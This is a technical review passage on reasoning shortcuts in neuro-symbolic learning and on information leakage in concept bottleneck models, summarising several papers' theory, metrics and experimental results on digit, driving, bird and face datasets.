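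The two failures are puzzling because each round fixes a meaning that was still open. The repair should therefore finish within 8 rounds for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA, but it did not succeed on either within the limit of 100. Takemura and colleagues attribute the SDD-OIA failure to weak constraints, which would explain a slow repair but not one that takes more than 21 rounds. The cause may be a fault in the implementation. When Takemura and colleagues chose the repairs at random, 80% of the runs on CLE4EVR succeeded.

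### A unique solution and a trained model

He and Li tied concept error to how much the possible solutions disagree. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, they also proved that a task is learnable exactly when the constraint problem derived from it has one solution. In the four-digit example, adding 5 + 5 = 10 makes all the remaining solutions agree on 4 and 5, so only 3 and 2 stay uncertain. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the solutions disagree on all ten digits.

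He and Li show which concepts the data can determine, and Takemura and colleagues give a way to check a particular set of rules before training. Neither result guarantees that a given training run will succeed. Labels for 4 and 9 give MNIST-EvenOdd a unique solution, but DeepProbLog still misclassified nearly every digit.

### How much separation contributes

Processing the digits separately still rules out almost all of the possible mappings from images to digits. In MNIST-EvenOdd, a network that processes both digits together can map each training pair to any pair with the same sum. That allows 63⁸, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁴, mappings for the 16 training pairs. Applying one network to each digit separately leaves 36.

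All 36 are already separated, so further separation cannot reduce them to one. That requires information from elsewhere, but very little of it. One more sum, 3 + 4 = 7, would be enough, as would labels for 4 and 9, or the products of the existing pairs.

As with the parity bits, such small additions are enough only because the concepts are separated. A label for 4 also determines the meanings of 0, 2, 6 and 8 through the sums, but only if the network classifies 4 the same way in every pair.

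## Models that learn the concepts and the rules together

The shortcut counts for parity, addition and driving assume that a person wrote the correct rules in advance. Some models have to learn the rules from data along with the concepts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* extends the theory to these models, including concept bottleneck models that train without concept labels.

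These models learn both the map α from true to learned concepts and the rules β. Training tests only the two together, by requiring β(α(g)) to equal the correct answer for every combination g of true concepts in the data. A *joint reasoning shortcut* is a pair (α, β) that reaches the best possible training score even though the concepts, the rules, or both lack their intended meaning.

### Odd and even sums

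Suppose a model must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data contain every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can reduce each digit to its parity (0 for even, 1 for odd) and subtract the second parity from the first.

| Digits | Correct answer | Parities | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 0 (even) | 0, 0 | 0 |
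| 3 and 5 | 0 (even) | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 (odd) | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 3 (not in training) | 1 (odd) | 0, 1 | −1 |

Subtraction works on all the training pairs but fails on the missing ones. If the model can only output 0 or 1, the rule "odd exactly when the first digit is odd and the second is even" fits the training data equally well but gets every missing pair wrong.

The concepts here are separated because each depends on only one digit. They have collapsed from ten values to two, but even reading the digits correctly would not determine the rule. A rule for two digits is a table with 100 entries, and the training data leave 25 of them blank. The model could fill in those entries in 2²⁵ (about 34 million) ways, only one of which is correct.

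With complete data, a model could still reduce digits to parities, but it would have to learn that the sum is odd when the parities differ. It would then answer every pair correctly. The model is correct if the designer wanted parities as concepts, but if the designer wanted digits, it has learned a joint shortcut and nobody can reuse its concepts for addition.

### Success up to renaming

A model that learns its own rules has no reason to use the designer's names. The paper therefore accepts any solution that differs from the true one only by a reordering P of the concepts and a one-to-one relabelling ψ of each concept's values, as long as the rules undo both changes:

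α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where β\* is the true rule. For example, a car's first concept might detect pedestrians and its second might switch on when there is *no* red light. If the car has learned to stop when the first is on or the second is off, it has the intended solution under different names. With the fixed rule "stop if either is on", the same concepts would make it stop on an empty road.

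This standard requires disentanglement in the looser sense, in which each learned concept is a relabelled copy of one true concept. Otherwise nobody could name the concepts one by one, and the learned rules would be unreadable.

Renaming needs some labelled test examples. The researchers measure the correlation between each true concept value and each learned one, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. One bottleneck model trained on addition read 4 as "0", 3 as "1" and 6 as "2". Its rule table listed "0" plus "0" as 8 and "0" plus "1" as 7. After renaming, the table matched ordinary addition.

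Renaming concepts can't undo collapse, and matching can fail when concepts are mixed, even if no information is lost. If C₁ is on when exactly one of two properties is present, C₂ copies the second property, and all four combinations of the properties are equally common, then C₁ has zero correlation with either property. The algorithm therefore has no basis for matching C₁. A lookup table for whole concept vectors could decode this model with only four entries, but it would need about two million for the 21 concepts of the BDD-OIA driving data.

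### How many more shortcuts there are

The driving rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" allows 26 shortcuts when the rule is fixed and the network is unrestricted. If the model also learns the rule, 216 pairs of a concept map and a rule give the right action in every scene. Eight of these are the intended solution under different names, which leaves 208 joint shortcuts.

Separation removes all 208. If each learned concept depends only on its own true concept, neither can be constant, because the action depends on both. Each concept must then be either correct or inverted, and the four scenes determine the rule. But this argument requires two-valued concepts. A learned digit concept can lose information without becoming constant, for example by keeping only the digit's parity.

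The researchers counted the shortcuts for the odd-or-even task with complete data and a network that reads each digit separately. They used smaller sets of digits to make the counting feasible, and the larger counts are approximate.

| Digit values | Fixed rules | Learned rules | Learned rules, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 127 |
| 6 | 2,980 | 4.5 × 10¹¹ | 17,400 |
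| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

The third column exaggerates the difference. With four digit values, a model that keeps only parities uses 4 of the 16 entries in its rule table. The other 12 can take any values, which gives 4,096 versions of the same model in practice. The last column counts these versions as one, and by that count learning the rules roughly doubles the number of shortcuts for four digit values and multiplies it by 16 for eight. The unused entries still matter if someone later corrects the concepts, because the model will then start to use them.

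### When the data determine both

The paper proves that a model with the best possible training score has the intended concepts and rules if two conditions hold, on top of the counting theorem's assumptions that the input determines the true concepts and these determine the answer:

- No joint shortcut exists among models that always commit to one concept vector.
- If two concept vectors lead to different answers, dividing probability between them makes the model less confident than it would be with the better of the two alone.

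The last condition, *extremality*, prevents a model from gaining by splitting its probability between concept vectors. DeepProbLog satisfies it because its answer probabilities are weighted averages. A bottleneck model's learned layer may not satisfy it, but in one such model trained on addition, 95% of the pairs of concept vectors did, and the largest violation was about 0.001.

Addition has no joint shortcuts if one network reads both digits separately and the data include every pair. As with fixed rules, pairs of equal digits stop the network from merging two digits. Once the digits are kept distinct, every entry in the rule table appears in the data. In the odd-or-even task, pairs of equal digits don't prevent merging, because their sum is always even.

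### Six models on two digit tasks

The experiments compared DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules, with five models that learned the rules. One was a concept bottleneck model with no concept labels. Two were versions of Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a truth table. The original uses fuzzy logic, and the researchers built the other with probabilistic logic. The fourth was BEARS, an ensemble method, which they adapted so that several extractors shared one learned table. The fifth was a self-explaining neural network, which reconstructs its input from its concepts and weights those concepts differently for each image.

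The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. The researchers scored the concepts after renaming them, and scored the rules by feeding correct concepts, labelled with the model's own names, into its inference layer.

| Model | Sum: answers | Sum: concepts | Sum: rules | Odd/even: answers | Odd/even: concepts | Odd/even: collapse | Odd/even: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | given |
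| Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Probabilistic version | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| BEARS, learned rules | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Most of the models recovered both the digits and the rule on addition, but none did on the odd-or-even task. There, the two symbolic learners had a collapse score of 0.80, which means they used only two of the ten digit values. Their concept score of 0.07 matches what a model would get if it read every even digit as one value and every odd digit as another. The researchers attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to find simple solutions.

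The rule scores measure how well the rules would work with correct digits, including values the model never used in training. A model that distinguishes digits only by parity can therefore have the right rule for its own two values and still score at chance, near 0.5.

Avoiding shortcuts in theory was not always enough in practice, since the theorem covers only models with the best possible score. When the bottleneck model was trained without its small entropy penalty, it still scored 0.98 on the answers to addition, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37.

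The pattern was similar on Clevr, a set of rendered scenes that the models sorted into three classes using rules such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". Three models scored 0.99 on answers and between 0.19 and 0.25 on concepts. The two that learned their rules scored 0.01 on them when tested on randomly chosen combinations of objects. On BDD-OIA, the bottleneck model scored 0.62 on actions, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on rules. It hardly collapsed, so its concepts were poor for some other reason. Its training was far from optimal, and many of its errors may be ordinary ones.

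### Accurate concepts with the wrong rules

The researchers also trained the bottleneck model on the odd-or-even data with the missing pairs, adding labels for all the concepts, labels for the rules, or both. A rule label gives the inference layer two true digits and the correct answer.

| Labels | Answers: training pairs | Answers: missing pairs | Rules: training pairs | Rules: missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
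| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Rules | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Concepts | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Without labels, the model got almost every missing pair wrong, as expected if it had learned "first odd, second even" as its rule. Concept labels raised the score only to 0.40, because they contain no information about the 25 blank entries in the rule table. Adding rule labels raised it to 0.97, but these labels appear to cover all 100 pairs, so the training data probably included the answers for the missing ones.

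Strong correlations between concepts cause the same problem. If every pedestrian in the driving data crosses at a red light, a model that recognizes every concept correctly can still learn to stop only for red lights. It will then drive on when someone crosses at a green light.

The second row is harder to explain. The same network reads both digits, and the true rule gives the same answer in either order. If the model had learned this rule and always output definite digits, it couldn't be correct for 3 and 4 but wrong for 4 and 3. A possible explanation is that the inference layer receives probabilities instead of definite digits. It can then give the correct answer for every definite pair and still respond differently to mixtures of them.

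This might also explain a result on addition with complete data. When the researchers supplied concept labels for 20% of the digit pairs, the bottleneck model scored 0.99 on concepts and 0.98 on answers, but only 0.67 on rules. The layer may have relied on extra information in the probabilities, a form of leakage.

### Remedies that no longer work

On the odd-or-even task with complete data, concept labels improved the concepts and the rules and reduced collapse. Reconstruction, the entropy penalty and contrastive training did not further improve the concepts or rules, either separately or all together. But contrastive training, which encourages a network to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, consistently reduced collapse. Results on Clevr were similar.

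The researchers analysed multi-task learning only in theory. With fixed rules, a second task can leave only one solution, as adding a product task to the sum task did, though not every second task does. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues pair the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 with a second task, deciding whether the first digit is larger. A model can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, and get both tasks right.

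When the rules are learned and the extractor is unrestricted, no number of extra tasks can guarantee disentangled concepts. Extra tasks can at best force different concept vectors to stay different, because the inference layer can learn to undo any one-to-one map. For two binary concepts, there are 24 such maps, and only eight of them simply reorder or relabel the concepts. The other 16 include mixtures in which C₁ is on when exactly one property is present. Reconstruction has the same limit. An extractor that processes each concept separately rules out these 16 maps, which extra tasks can't do.

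### Symbols that fit a flawed program

Rules can also be wrong because a person wrote them badly. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* studies this case with Scallop, a system that trains a neural network through a fixed, human-written program. The paper's term *symbol hallucination* covers both ordinary reasoning shortcuts and cases where the program is so flawed that the correct symbols would give the wrong answer.

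In one story about family relationships, the correct facts weren't enough for the program to deduce the answer. Scallop's network added the false fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program then answered correctly.

The researchers compared Scallop with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a large pretrained model that they prompted for symbols without training it on the tasks. On the questions that Scallop answered correctly and Gemini got wrong, Scallop's symbols were right 0% of the time for the family stories, 14% for questions about rendered objects and 16% for identifying plants from leaves. These figures cover only the questions on which Scallop beat Gemini, so they don't describe its correct answers in general. On the family stories and the rendered objects, the best prompted model was more accurate than Scallop overall.

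The leaf program is a decision tree that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture. Because some of these features are hard to see in a photograph, the researchers asked people to judge Scallop's symbols. People rejected 59% of its edge descriptions and 60% of its shape descriptions. Their judgements of texture barely agreed beyond chance, so texture may not be visible in the images. In such cases the network may have learned which description leads to the right species without detecting the feature.

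This resembles a joint shortcut because the answer is right even though the symbols and the rules both contain errors. But Scallop's program is fixed, so the network has to compensate for the program's flaws. A model that learned its rules could correct the program instead, or it could learn a new pair of errors that cancel out.

The comparison with language models is weaker. In these experiments, Gemini supplied symbols to a human-written program, and having a model choose both the symbols and the program remained an open problem. Prompting also lacks the training signal that pushes symbols towards whatever gives the right answer. Gemini still misread objects, but a person could trace a wrong answer to the wrong symbol that caused it. Fine-tuning on final answers would restore that signal. According to the paper, this risks the same problems, although a capable base model should reduce them.

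## Concept bottleneck models whose concepts carry extra information

Concept labels are the most direct defence against wrong concepts. A network that classifies every 4 as a 9 can't fit labels that mark those images as 4s. Concept bottleneck models usually train on labels for every concept, so their concepts should be the most likely to match their names. But a label only determines which side of a threshold a concept's score should fall on. The score can still vary within that range, and the layer that predicts the answer can use the variation.

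### Fur, tails and the difference between 0.6 and 0.9

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) explains this with a classifier of cats and dogs whose concepts include "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so these two concepts can't tell them apart. Suppose the network gives the following scores.

| Animal | "Fur" | "Tail" | What a person reads | "Fur" minus "tail" |
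|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.6 | fur and tail | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.9 | fur and tail | −0.3 |

A person who takes any score above 0.5 to mean "present" sees the same two correct concepts for every animal. These rounded concepts are perfectly accurate and perfectly separated, but they can't identify the species better than chance. The final layer receives the scores before rounding, when both also depend on the species, so it can name every animal correctly by subtracting one score from the other.

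Training can reward this. Koh and colleagues studied several ways to train these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). *Joint* training minimises the errors in the concepts and in the answer together:

λ · L_concepts + L_label,

where λ sets the weight on the concepts. If both scores were always close to 1, the label loss could not fall below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the loss of a coin toss. Scores of 0.99 and 0.98 add only 0.03 to the concept loss, summed over the two concepts, and a final layer with large weights can then bring the label loss close to zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total for any λ below about 23. With a smaller gap between the scores, it pays at higher values of λ too.

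The alternatives are *sequential* training, in which the extractor learns first and the final layer then learns from its scores, and *independent* training, in which the final layer learns from the true concept labels. Models also differ in what the final layer receives, which is probabilities in a *soft* model, the unbounded scores used to compute those probabilities in a *logit* model, and only a yes or no for each concept in a *hard* model.

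### What researchers found in 2021 and 2022

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) used interpretability tools to trace concept predictions back to the input and found that the predictions did not correspond to anything meaningful there. They suspected that joint training was the cause and suggested training the concept extractor without reference to the answer.

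A concept's score can carry information beyond whether the concept is true. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an extractor on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were always false. A second network then had to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. If the scores had shown only that both concepts were false, the network would have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The scores differed between digits because a probability reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and some digits lie closer to it than others.

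Havasi and colleagues measured the effect on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 concepts such as wing colour. In the concept column, an image counts as correct only if the model predicts all 112 concepts correctly.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
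| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

When trained with a low weight on the concepts, the soft model almost never predicted all of them correctly but still classified four in five birds correctly. The autoregressive model predicts concepts one at a time, using earlier predictions to make later ones, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. It predicted concepts best in the comparison because it lets them depend on each other. This dependence helps when concepts appear in their usual combinations, but it is the opposite of disentanglement and could reduce accuracy on a bird with an unusual combination.

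### Correcting a concept by hand

One attraction of a concept bottleneck model is that a person can correct its concept predictions. If a doctor sees that the model has predicted the wrong grade for a tumour, the doctor can enter the right one, and the final layer recomputes the diagnosis. Researchers call this an *intervention*.

Correcting a concept also tests in practice whether it carries only its own meaning, because the correction replaces the score with the true value and deletes everything else the score carried. In the example with cats and dogs, the model is already right that the dog has fur, but when a person confirms this by setting "fur" to 1, the dog's difference changes from −0.3 to 0.1 and the model calls the dog a cat. Setting both concepts to 1 makes the difference zero for either animal.

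In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) quantify the test. They take the accuracy of a final layer trained on true concepts and subtract the accuracy of the model's own final layer when it receives the true value of every concept. A score of zero means the two layers are equally accurate. They compared two soft models on 3dshapes, a set of rendered scenes. Both had perfect concept and label accuracy, but one scored 0.000 and the other 0.674. When given the true concept values, the second model mislabeled about two thirds of the scenes.

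A bad result always indicates leakage, but a good one doesn't rule it out. For example, a score may contain extra information that the current final layer ignores but a layer trained later for another task could use. The test also doesn't identify which concept is responsible.

### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure the extra information directly. They use *entropy* H(A), the average number of bits needed to specify A, and *mutual information* I(A; B), the number of bits that A reveals about B. With G_i for a true concept, C_i for the learned score and Y for the label, their *concepts-task leakage* is

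CTL_i = max(0, [I(C_i; Y) − I(G_i; Y)] / H(Y)).

The measure is how much more information the learned score gives about the answer than the true concept does. If cats and dogs are equally common, the answer contains one bit. The true value of "fur" gives no information about it and the learned score determines it completely, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Leakage would also be 1 if the scores for the two animals were 0.99 and 0.98, because the measure doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are.

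*Interconcept leakage* applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(C_i; C_j) / √(H(C_i) H(C_j)) − I(G_i; G_j) / √(H(G_i) H(G_j))).

Subtracting the second term matters because real concepts are often related. For example, a tumour's grade correlates with its stage, and a good model should reproduce that correlation without exaggerating it. Both scores are averages over all concepts or pairs.

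The researchers tested the scores on three artificial data sets, each with weakly and strongly correlated concepts. TabularToy has three concepts and seven numbers per example, dSprites has five concepts and images of flat shapes, and 3dshapes has six concepts. They trained 60 or 70 soft and logit models on each version. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the loss of accuracy after correcting every concept. The last column shows an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which is computed by training extra networks to predict each true concept from the other learned ones.

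| Data | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weak correlations | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites, weak | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 3dshapes, weak | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| TabularToy, strong | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Parisini and colleagues conclude that both of their scores consistently beat the older one. The table supports this for CTL, but ICL beats the older score on only three of the six data sets. CTL explains between 29% and 71% of the variation in how much harm a correction does, so it is useful as a warning but can't replace testing the correction. It predicts this harm least well where the true concepts are strongly correlated, as they usually are in real data.

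Both scores look at concepts singly or in pairs, so they can miss information spread over several. Suppose "fur" and "tail" each score 0.9 or 0.6 equally often for both animals, but the two scores match for cats and differ for dogs. Neither score reveals the species or predicts the other, yet together they give the answer away to any final layer flexible enough to compare them. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that would catch this:

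I(Y; C | G) = H(Y | G) − H(Y | C, G).

This measure gives the information about the answer that all the scores together provide beyond the true concepts, which is one bit here. Estimating it requires two well-calibrated classifiers. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, but a few were negative, which is impossible for the true value.

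Parisini and colleagues also used their scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as they put more weight on the concept labels, but it levelled off above zero, and at a higher level for logit models than for soft ones. It was higher in eight of nine comparisons when they removed about a third of the concepts, and in seven of nine when the final layer was too simple for the task. Another option is to change the training loss. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this by training each concept's internal representation to be predictable from that concept alone.

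*Concept embedding models* leaked at every setting the researchers tried. These models give each concept two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and pass a mixture of the two to the final layer. When a person marks a concept as present, the final layer receives the "present" vector. But the network computed that vector from the image, so it can still contain the answer. Correcting concepts by hand therefore doesn't expose leakage in these models. More concept supervision made the leakage worse in one respect, because the vectors then contained more information about the other concepts.

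### Looking at the wrong part of the image

A concept bottleneck model can also score a concept using irrelevant parts of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept's *local region* as the smallest set of input features that determines it, such as the pixels of a bird's tail for "tail colour". If the model uses only this region to score the concept, the score shouldn't change when the rest of the image does.

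Their simplest images have up to eight positions, each with a triangle or a square. The shapes are independent, so a network gains nothing by looking at one position to judge another. All their models reached perfect accuracy on concepts and answers, but an algorithm that altered only the pixels outside a concept's region could change the model's score for that concept by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For networks with seven layers, it could change the score by more than 0.9.

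Images altered in this way may not resemble real photographs, so the researchers also blacked out parts of images. They used the same shapes, the CUB birds, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes. The table gives the average change in a concept's score.

| Data and model | Own region blacked out | Another concept's region blacked out |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
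| Birds, standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Scenes, standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes, concept embeddings | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On the artificial shapes, the standard bottleneck model mostly relied on the relevant part of the image, but on the birds, hiding that part affected its predictions hardly more than hiding an unrelated one. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail's colour after the researchers had covered the tail. They conclude that it infers the colour from the body and head.

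The bird labels encourage models to encode extra information in their concepts. As Havasi and colleagues describe, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species that species' most common concept values. A network that recognises the species from the head can therefore predict the label for "tail colour" without seeing the tail. In photographs where a branch hides the tail, it will score better than a network that looks only at the tail.

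Raman and colleagues prove a more general version. Suppose that s values of other concepts each imply the concept in question with probability at least 1 − α, and that each occurs in at least a fraction β of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the other concepts has an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

The second term is the chance that none of the clues is present, if they occur independently. With ten clues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.3, the error is below 5%. So labels can't ensure that a network uses the right region if the concepts in the data are closely related. In the experiments, training on more combinations of concepts helped. The score for a concept then varied less across images that shared it but differed in other concepts.

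Their advice to use concept embeddings is less convincing. Concept embeddings reduced the effect of adversarial changes on the shapes from 1.00 to 0.72, but in the blackout test on the same images, they reacted almost as strongly to the wrong region as to the right one, unlike the standard bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues' results on leakage are another reason for caution.

### Bottlenecks labelled by vision-language models

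Labelling 112 concepts in thousands of photographs is expensive, so several recent methods use a pretrained vision-language model to do it. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2026, first released in 2025), Debole, Barbiero and colleagues tested how this affects the concepts.

They measured separation with the DCI disentanglement score. It trains a model, such as a random forest, to predict the true concepts from the learned ones, and records how much each learned concept contributes to each prediction. If P_ij is the share of learned concept i's total contribution that goes to true concept j, and there are k concepts, then

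D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij · log_k P_ij.

With two concepts, the score for C₁ depends on how its contribution divides between G₁ and G₂.

| Share for G₁ | Share for G₂ | D₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

A small amount of mixing lowers the DCI score a lot. But like the looser definition of disentanglement, DCI gives a perfect score to a concept that is inverted or that perfectly tracks the wrong property, as in the last row.

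To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the answer. For every ℓ, they trained one simple classifier on the first ℓ true concepts and another on the first ℓ learned ones. The leakage score is the average advantage of the learned concepts, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

The comparison used the data sets Shapes3d, CelebA and CUB. Shapes3d has rendered objects and 42 concepts, and the model predicts whether the object is a red pill. CelebA has photographs of celebrities and 39 concepts, from which the model predicts gender. A standard bottleneck trained on human labels served as the reference. LaBo and the label-free bottleneck both use the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a concept's description. VLG-CBM uses labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, and a simple baseline asks the vision-language model LLaVA whether each concept is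 present.

| Data | Source of concepts | Answers (F1) | Concepts (AUC) | Leakage | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | LLaVA baseline | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
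| | LLaVA baseline | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | LLaVA baseline | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

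Random guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, but many of the printed values are far lower, so they are best compared with each other.

Models with poor concepts often still made good predictions. On CelebA, all three specialised methods predicted gender better than the bottleneck with human labels, but their concepts were much worse. On the birds, the label-free bottleneck was one point behind the bottleneck with human labels in predicting species, but 66 points behind on concepts.

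Across 75 trained models, concept accuracy and separation rose and fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but leakage did not follow either. With human labels on Shapes3d, the concepts were almost perfectly accurate and separated, but they still leaked. On the bird dataset, the label-free bottleneck had badly entangled concepts but a leakage score of only 0.01.

The leakage score counts only what the learned concepts reveal beyond the true ones, and on CUB the true concepts are already enough to identify the species, so that low figure is not a sign of clean concepts. Debole and colleagues also warn that a model with poor answers automatically gets a low leakage score. On CUB, the rank correlation between answer quality and leakage was 0.97.

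The quality of the concepts depended heavily on the annotator. Grounding DINO labelled the birds with 97% precision and 90% recall, and VLG-CBM learned fairly good bird concepts from those labels. On Shapes3d, Grounding DINO's precision was only 18%, perhaps because rendered objects look unlike the photographs it was trained on. The researchers chose small models to keep costs down and note that larger ones might annotate better. But better labels would only bring these methods closer to the bottleneck with human labels, and that bottleneck leaked on all three data sets.

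### Concept regions inside foundation models

The CLIP-based methods assume that images with a given concept lie close together in the model's internal space and apart from other images. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for 1,000 visual concepts in several pretrained models. For each concept, they fitted a region, which they call a capsule, around the internal vectors of 50 images that contain it. The capsule is a cone around the average direction, cut off at the smallest and largest vector lengths.

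On average, about 94% of new images with a concept fell inside its region, but so did most images without it. Tang and colleagues' disentanglement score is the share of images in the region that have the concept, when half of the test images have it, so 0.5 means no separation. The score averaged 0.55 and 0.53 in two versions of CLIP, and between 0.50 and 0.53 in the parts of the vision-language models Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5. In the smaller CLIP model, these averages imply that about three-quarters of the images without a concept fall inside its region.

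In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, concepts defined by particular words separated best, scoring 0.79, compared with 0.61 for mathematical concepts and 0.57 for broader categories of meaning. Several vision networks separated concepts more clearly in their last layers, while the language model separated them less clearly there.

The models may still represent the concepts despite these figures. The region stretches to the most distant of the 50 examples, so one unusual photograph can make it much too wide, and a trained classifier might still find a clean boundary. But the label-free bottleneck and LaBo start from the angle between an image's vector and that of a concept's description, so they rely on a similar kind of cone. Overlapping cones help to explain why their concepts were so entangled. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about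 the strongest models of 2026.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Some leakage is useful. If the only concepts are "fur" and "tail", a model without leakage can't distinguish cats from dogs. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task with three independent concepts in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are present, then left out the third concept. A classifier given the true values of the other two had an AUC of 0.875. A soft bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999 because its concept scores also carried information about the missing one. Parisini and colleagues add that interconcept leakage can correct errors, since one concept's score can make up for a mistake in another.

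Extra information in the concepts makes the model's explanation false. The explanation attributes the label "cat" to fur and a tail, but the prediction also depends on the extra information, which a person may erase by correcting either concept.

The extra information also improves accuracy less than Mahinpei and colleagues' example suggests if training puts enough weight, λ, on the concepts. Parisini and colleagues compared soft and hard models at high λ, first with about a third of the concepts removed, then with all the concepts kept and a final layer too simple for the task.

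| Data | Missing concepts: soft | Missing concepts: hard | Simple final layer: soft | Simple final layer: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 0.799 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| dSprites | 0.682 | 0.701 | 0.983 | 0.928 |
| 3dshapes | 0.675 | 0.653 | 0.998 | 0.854 |

With missing concepts, the soft models gained two points at most and lost two on dSprites. Their only clear gains came where the final layer was too simple. The concepts in those tasks fully determine the answer, so a more flexible final layer would solve the problem without leakage, though people would find it harder to read.

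Where something really is missing, a separate channel can carry it. Havasi and colleagues add a set of unnamed binary concepts to a hard bottleneck. The named concepts learn from their labels as before, and the unnamed ones learn whatever else helps with the answer. To decide whether a task needs this, they estimate a *completeness score*,

I(Y; G) / I(Y; G, X),

which is the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain, where X is the input. It is 0 for cats and dogs with only "fur" and "tail", and 1 if the list is complete.

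They tested the channel on CUB and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a score that warns of a patient's decline. When only some of the concepts were available, the extra channel closed the accuracy gap between hard and soft models. Correcting concepts by hand still helped. On the hospital records, it helped as much as in a model trained on all the concepts, and on CUB it was slightly less effective only for the first one or two groups of concepts.

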